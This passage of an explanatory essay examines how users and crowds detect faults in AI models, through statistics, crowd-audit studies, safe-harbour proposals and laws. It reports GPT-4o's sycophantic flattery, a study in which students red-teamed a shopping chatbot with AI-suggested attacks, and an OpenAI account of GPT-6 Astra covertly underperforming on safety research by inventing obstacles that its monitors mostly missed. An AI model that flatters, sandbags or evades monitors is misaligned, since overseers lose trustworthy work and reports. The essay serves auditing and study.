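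OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

Users could see the flattery but not its cause. In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed it to a combination of changes. One was a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can favour agreeable answers.

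If that is right, users helped cause the fault as well as find it, perhaps because they could see different things in each case. Someone who gets praise for her business plan may well click thumbs-up, but if she then sees ChatGPT praise a stranger's terrible plan just as warmly, she learns that the praise is worthless. The buttons recorded each user's reaction separately, but users could compare answers on social media.

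### Is Claude getting worse?

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse, and some suspected the company of saving computing power. Anthropic's incident notes, *Model output quality* (2025), confirm that some answers had got worse. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect in the last week. Another affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic eventually identified three bugs.

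Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" in an explanation quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*. Users had no way to check this claim, but the company thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. The first bug had been active for about four weeks before Anthropic opened its incident.

Similar complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began in March 2026. This time users also swapped benchmarks, prompts and side-by-side outputs to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Many thought Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to cut costs or free computing power for a newer one. Others suggested that users had got used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

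In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
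| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The changes affected different users at different times, so two programmers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The company said users made the fixes possible by sending feedback through the tool or posting examples that others could reproduce.

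A senior director at the chip company AMD posted a long analysis of Claude Code's logs to GitHub. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter who claimed to have written it said that Anthropic varied Claude's thinking with server load, had cut it to about a tenth on subscription plans, and had hidden it so that nobody would notice.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied in the same discussion under the username bcherny. He said the company had hidden Claude's thinking from the screen without reducing it, so the stored logs would make it look as though Claude had stopped thinking. He attributed a real drop in February and March to two changes in default settings, one of which was the cut to medium effort. Other users answered that the tool still rushed its work when they set the effort to high, which meant the lower default couldn't be the whole explanation. The bug that deleted earlier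 reasoning could explain what they saw, since it didn't depend on the effort setting.

The log analysis was also partly right about the source of the fault. Its apparent author thought subscribers were getting worse results than people who used the same model in other ways. Anthropic later confirmed that the problems had not affected the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. But the fault was in Claude Code and two related products, not in the subscription plan.

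The suspicion about computing power is harder to settle because outsiders can't tell how much the need to save it influenced Anthropic's decision to lower the default effort. The company says it did so because long thinking made the tool appear frozen, and it denies deliberately weakening its models. But less thinking also uses less computing power, and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

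Some complaints don't fit any of the three changes. Between 11 and 15 April, none of the changes was active for anyone with an up-to-date copy of Claude Code. On 24 April, four days after the last fix, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quoted a user who had found the tool "barely usable" for the past couple of days. There may have been a fourth fault, or the user may have had poor results by chance and blamed them on a problem that was in the news.

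### One use in ten thousand

A large crowd can catch faults that are too rare for an ordinary test to find. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and its developer tests it on 1,000 typical prompts. The chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

so the developer will probably miss it. It would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault even once. A million ordinary uses, on the other hand, would produce about 100 cases.

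This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users do. If they don't, running more of them may not help. The Claude Code bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, which happened when users took long breaks. A test that ran each task from start to finish without a break would never have triggered it, however many tasks it included.

Complaints, like the success stories on drivers' forums, don't show the total number of uses. Suppose a developer receives 20 true reports of the dangerous answer, and one in five people who get it report it. Then about 100 people got it. That's a rate of 1 in 10,000 if people used the chatbot a million times, but only 1 in a million if they used it 100 million times. Users usually don't know how many times people used the chatbot, though developers do.

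False reports can also outnumber true ones. If one in 10,000 of the people who got a normal answer mistakenly reported a fault, a million uses would produce about 100 false reports alongside the 20 true ones. The developer can tell many of them apart by rerunning the reported prompts, but this works poorly for an intermittent fault. InfoQ reports that one of the 2025 bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Even then, a developer who reran a reported prompt could easily have got a normal answer.

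### Giving the crowd a job

Several research projects try to get more useful evidence from users by organising their work. WeAudit, a system for testing image generators, takes users through six activities: exploring, inspecting the output, reflecting on it, reporting, discussing and verifying. According to Park and colleagues, users in a trial of several weeks found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and people who work on AI systems said they could act on the reports.

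Park and colleagues wanted to know which of these activities an AI system could take over. They asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend supplements to someone who couldn't afford medication. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI software that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half used the software first.

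With the software's help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent of attempts, but almost half of them never succeeded with or without it. Individual students also tried a wider range of attacks when they had help. Even without help, however, the students as a group tried every kind of attack and found every kind of failure in the study, because different people had different ideas.

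The software was less helpful for judging the results. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, although Park and colleagues counted only 51 as successful attacks. In 264 of the flagged exchanges, the student recorded the same type of failure as the software. The students submitted 150 of the software's 160 draft reports unchanged. Those reports contain the software's assessments, which are much less valuable than 71 independent opinions. The software and the shopping chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may share some blind spots.

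Park and colleagues also built a dashboard that shows developers both successful and unsuccessful attacks, so they can see the total number of attempts, which ordinary complaints don't reveal. One successful attack in two attempts would be alarming, but one in two hundred might not be.

A crowd can also decide which faults deserve attention. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to find faults and people to rank them. A language model, GPT-5.4, played 20 characters from each of several groups, such as men, women and non-binary people, and chose between two actions in an everyday situation. They collected 506 cases in which the groups chose differently. This count doesn't measure how common such bias is, because the software could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it found no difference.

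They then showed 500 Americans pairs of cases drawn from 306 of these and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed 52.9 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Two people would agree about that often if 62 percent of the crowd preferred one case over the other. Even a preference that weak can be detected across 8,010 choices. Seventy cases were clearly higher or lower priority than the rest, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

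A majority can overlook a fault because its members share the prejudice behind it. In one case, the model's female characters were more likely than its male characters to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". In another case, every non-binary character chose to make their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The crowd ranked that case 276th of 306, and some participants found the behaviour believable. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping minority opinions alongside the ranking and including people from the groups the cases portray.

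For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues worked with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i on designs for tools to audit AI. The paper includes a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook that mentions growing tensions and his death, but not that he had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief. Even a thousand testers might miss this omission if none of them had studied Hawaiian history.

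People can miss a fault even when asked to look for one. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine. The researchers had inserted the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" into the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney, which moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a painkiller brand.

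The participants at first accepted the results as genuine. They became suspicious only after the organisers had prompted them several times to look more closely. Earlier in the workshop, they had readily criticised a cruder search engine that matched keywords. Rezk and colleagues think the sensible results participants had already seen from the better engine made them less critical. With only 21 people and one planted fault, the study can't show how often this happens, but it gives reason to doubt that a crowd will catch plausible errors.

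### There is no payslip

The methods gig workers used to check their pay don't transfer easily to chatbots. The Shipt shoppers could compare each payment with what they would have earned under the old formula, but there is no formula for how good an essay or a piece of code should be. A user can check a factual answer against a reference book or run code to test it, but she may have no standard for checking advice about a quarrel with her sister.

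Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so one bad answer after an update doesn't show that the update caused it. The company may also change the model, its instructions or the surrounding software without telling anyone. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users can compare versions only if they saved their earlier results. The person who apparently wrote the Claude Code analysis had logs from before the decline, but said the tool deleted logs after 20 days by default, so most other users could compare only from memory.

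Public trackers try to detect changes in a model by giving it the same tasks at regular intervals. They can detect a large drop but easily miss a small one. In a broader set of tests, Anthropic found that an instruction to keep messages short had lowered one score by 3 percent. Suppose a tracker runs 50 coding tasks a day and the model normally solves 60 percent of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points, the tracker would need about 4,200 results from before the change and 4,200 from after it. Collecting them would take 84 days on each side of the change, but the instruction was in use for four days.

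Even a large change in a score can be misleading. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent in March 2023 to 2.4 percent in June. But every number in the test was prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested it on numbers that weren't prime, and concluded that the model had gone from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so it had been poor at the task in both months.

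The outside figures that Nolan reports about Claude have similar problems. Veracode, a security company, found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. The figures are nearly equal and come from different models, so they are hardly evidence that Claude Code got worse in March. The head of another security company said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality, which would be much better evidence if others could rerun the tasks.

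### Testing without losing an account

Users who find a fault need somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing from computer security, where companies have long taken reports from outside researchers and sometimes paid for them. Testers would fill in a standard form that identifies the version of the system and explains how to reproduce the fault. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports, and a shared centre would pass them on to other companies whose models might have the same problem.

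They also want developers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. This addresses the same fear that keeps drivers from experimenting. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, and to the company that question looks the same as a poisoner's. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, or anyone whose account the company closes could claim to have been testing.

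Under the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), participating developers of the most powerful models promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing those models and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure policy. The code also suggests monitoring these models after release through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties.

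### What insiders can measure

Even a well-protected crowd can't answer some questions. If a public chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, users learn that its safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do without them. They also can't see how a company uses its unreleased models.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, it put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Users could measure how much better each released model was than the last, but they couldn't separate AI's contribution from that of more staff or more chips. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,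 on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers can't check much of the conclusion.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes an investigation that began much as the users' did. Staff noticed that the company's model GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they gave it safety research. OpenAI then compared its work on matched coding tasks, where it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as research into making models more capable. OpenAI's automated monitors had mostly missed the underperformance, and the company hasn't found the exact cause.

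Outsiders could borrow this design, since it needs only the model and two descriptions of the same task. The YouTube testers did something similar when they changed one word in a title. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 16 percent, outsiders would need about 490 graded items under each description, which a few dozen volunteers could manage. They would have more trouble thinking of what to test. OpenAI's staff had the advantage of giving the model safety research every day and knowing what good work looked like.

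### Will the law use what users find?

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. An auditor with access to the company could ask for users' complaints and the number of uses, then calculate complaint rates, which outsiders can't do. But requiring an audit doesn't in itself oblige the auditor to look at complaints.

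The EU's AI Act relies mainly on documents and official assessors. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists researchers and civil society groups among possible external auditors. For some high-risk systems, however, "notified bodies", organisations that EU governments have approved, carry out the formal assessment before sale. They examine the technical documentation, check the risk management and test the system. The act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, so a group of users could submit its findings that way.

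California comes closest to giving the crowd a formal role. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from members of the public as well as from developers. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model. Flattery from a chatbot or lost context in a programming tool almost certainly wouldn't qualify.
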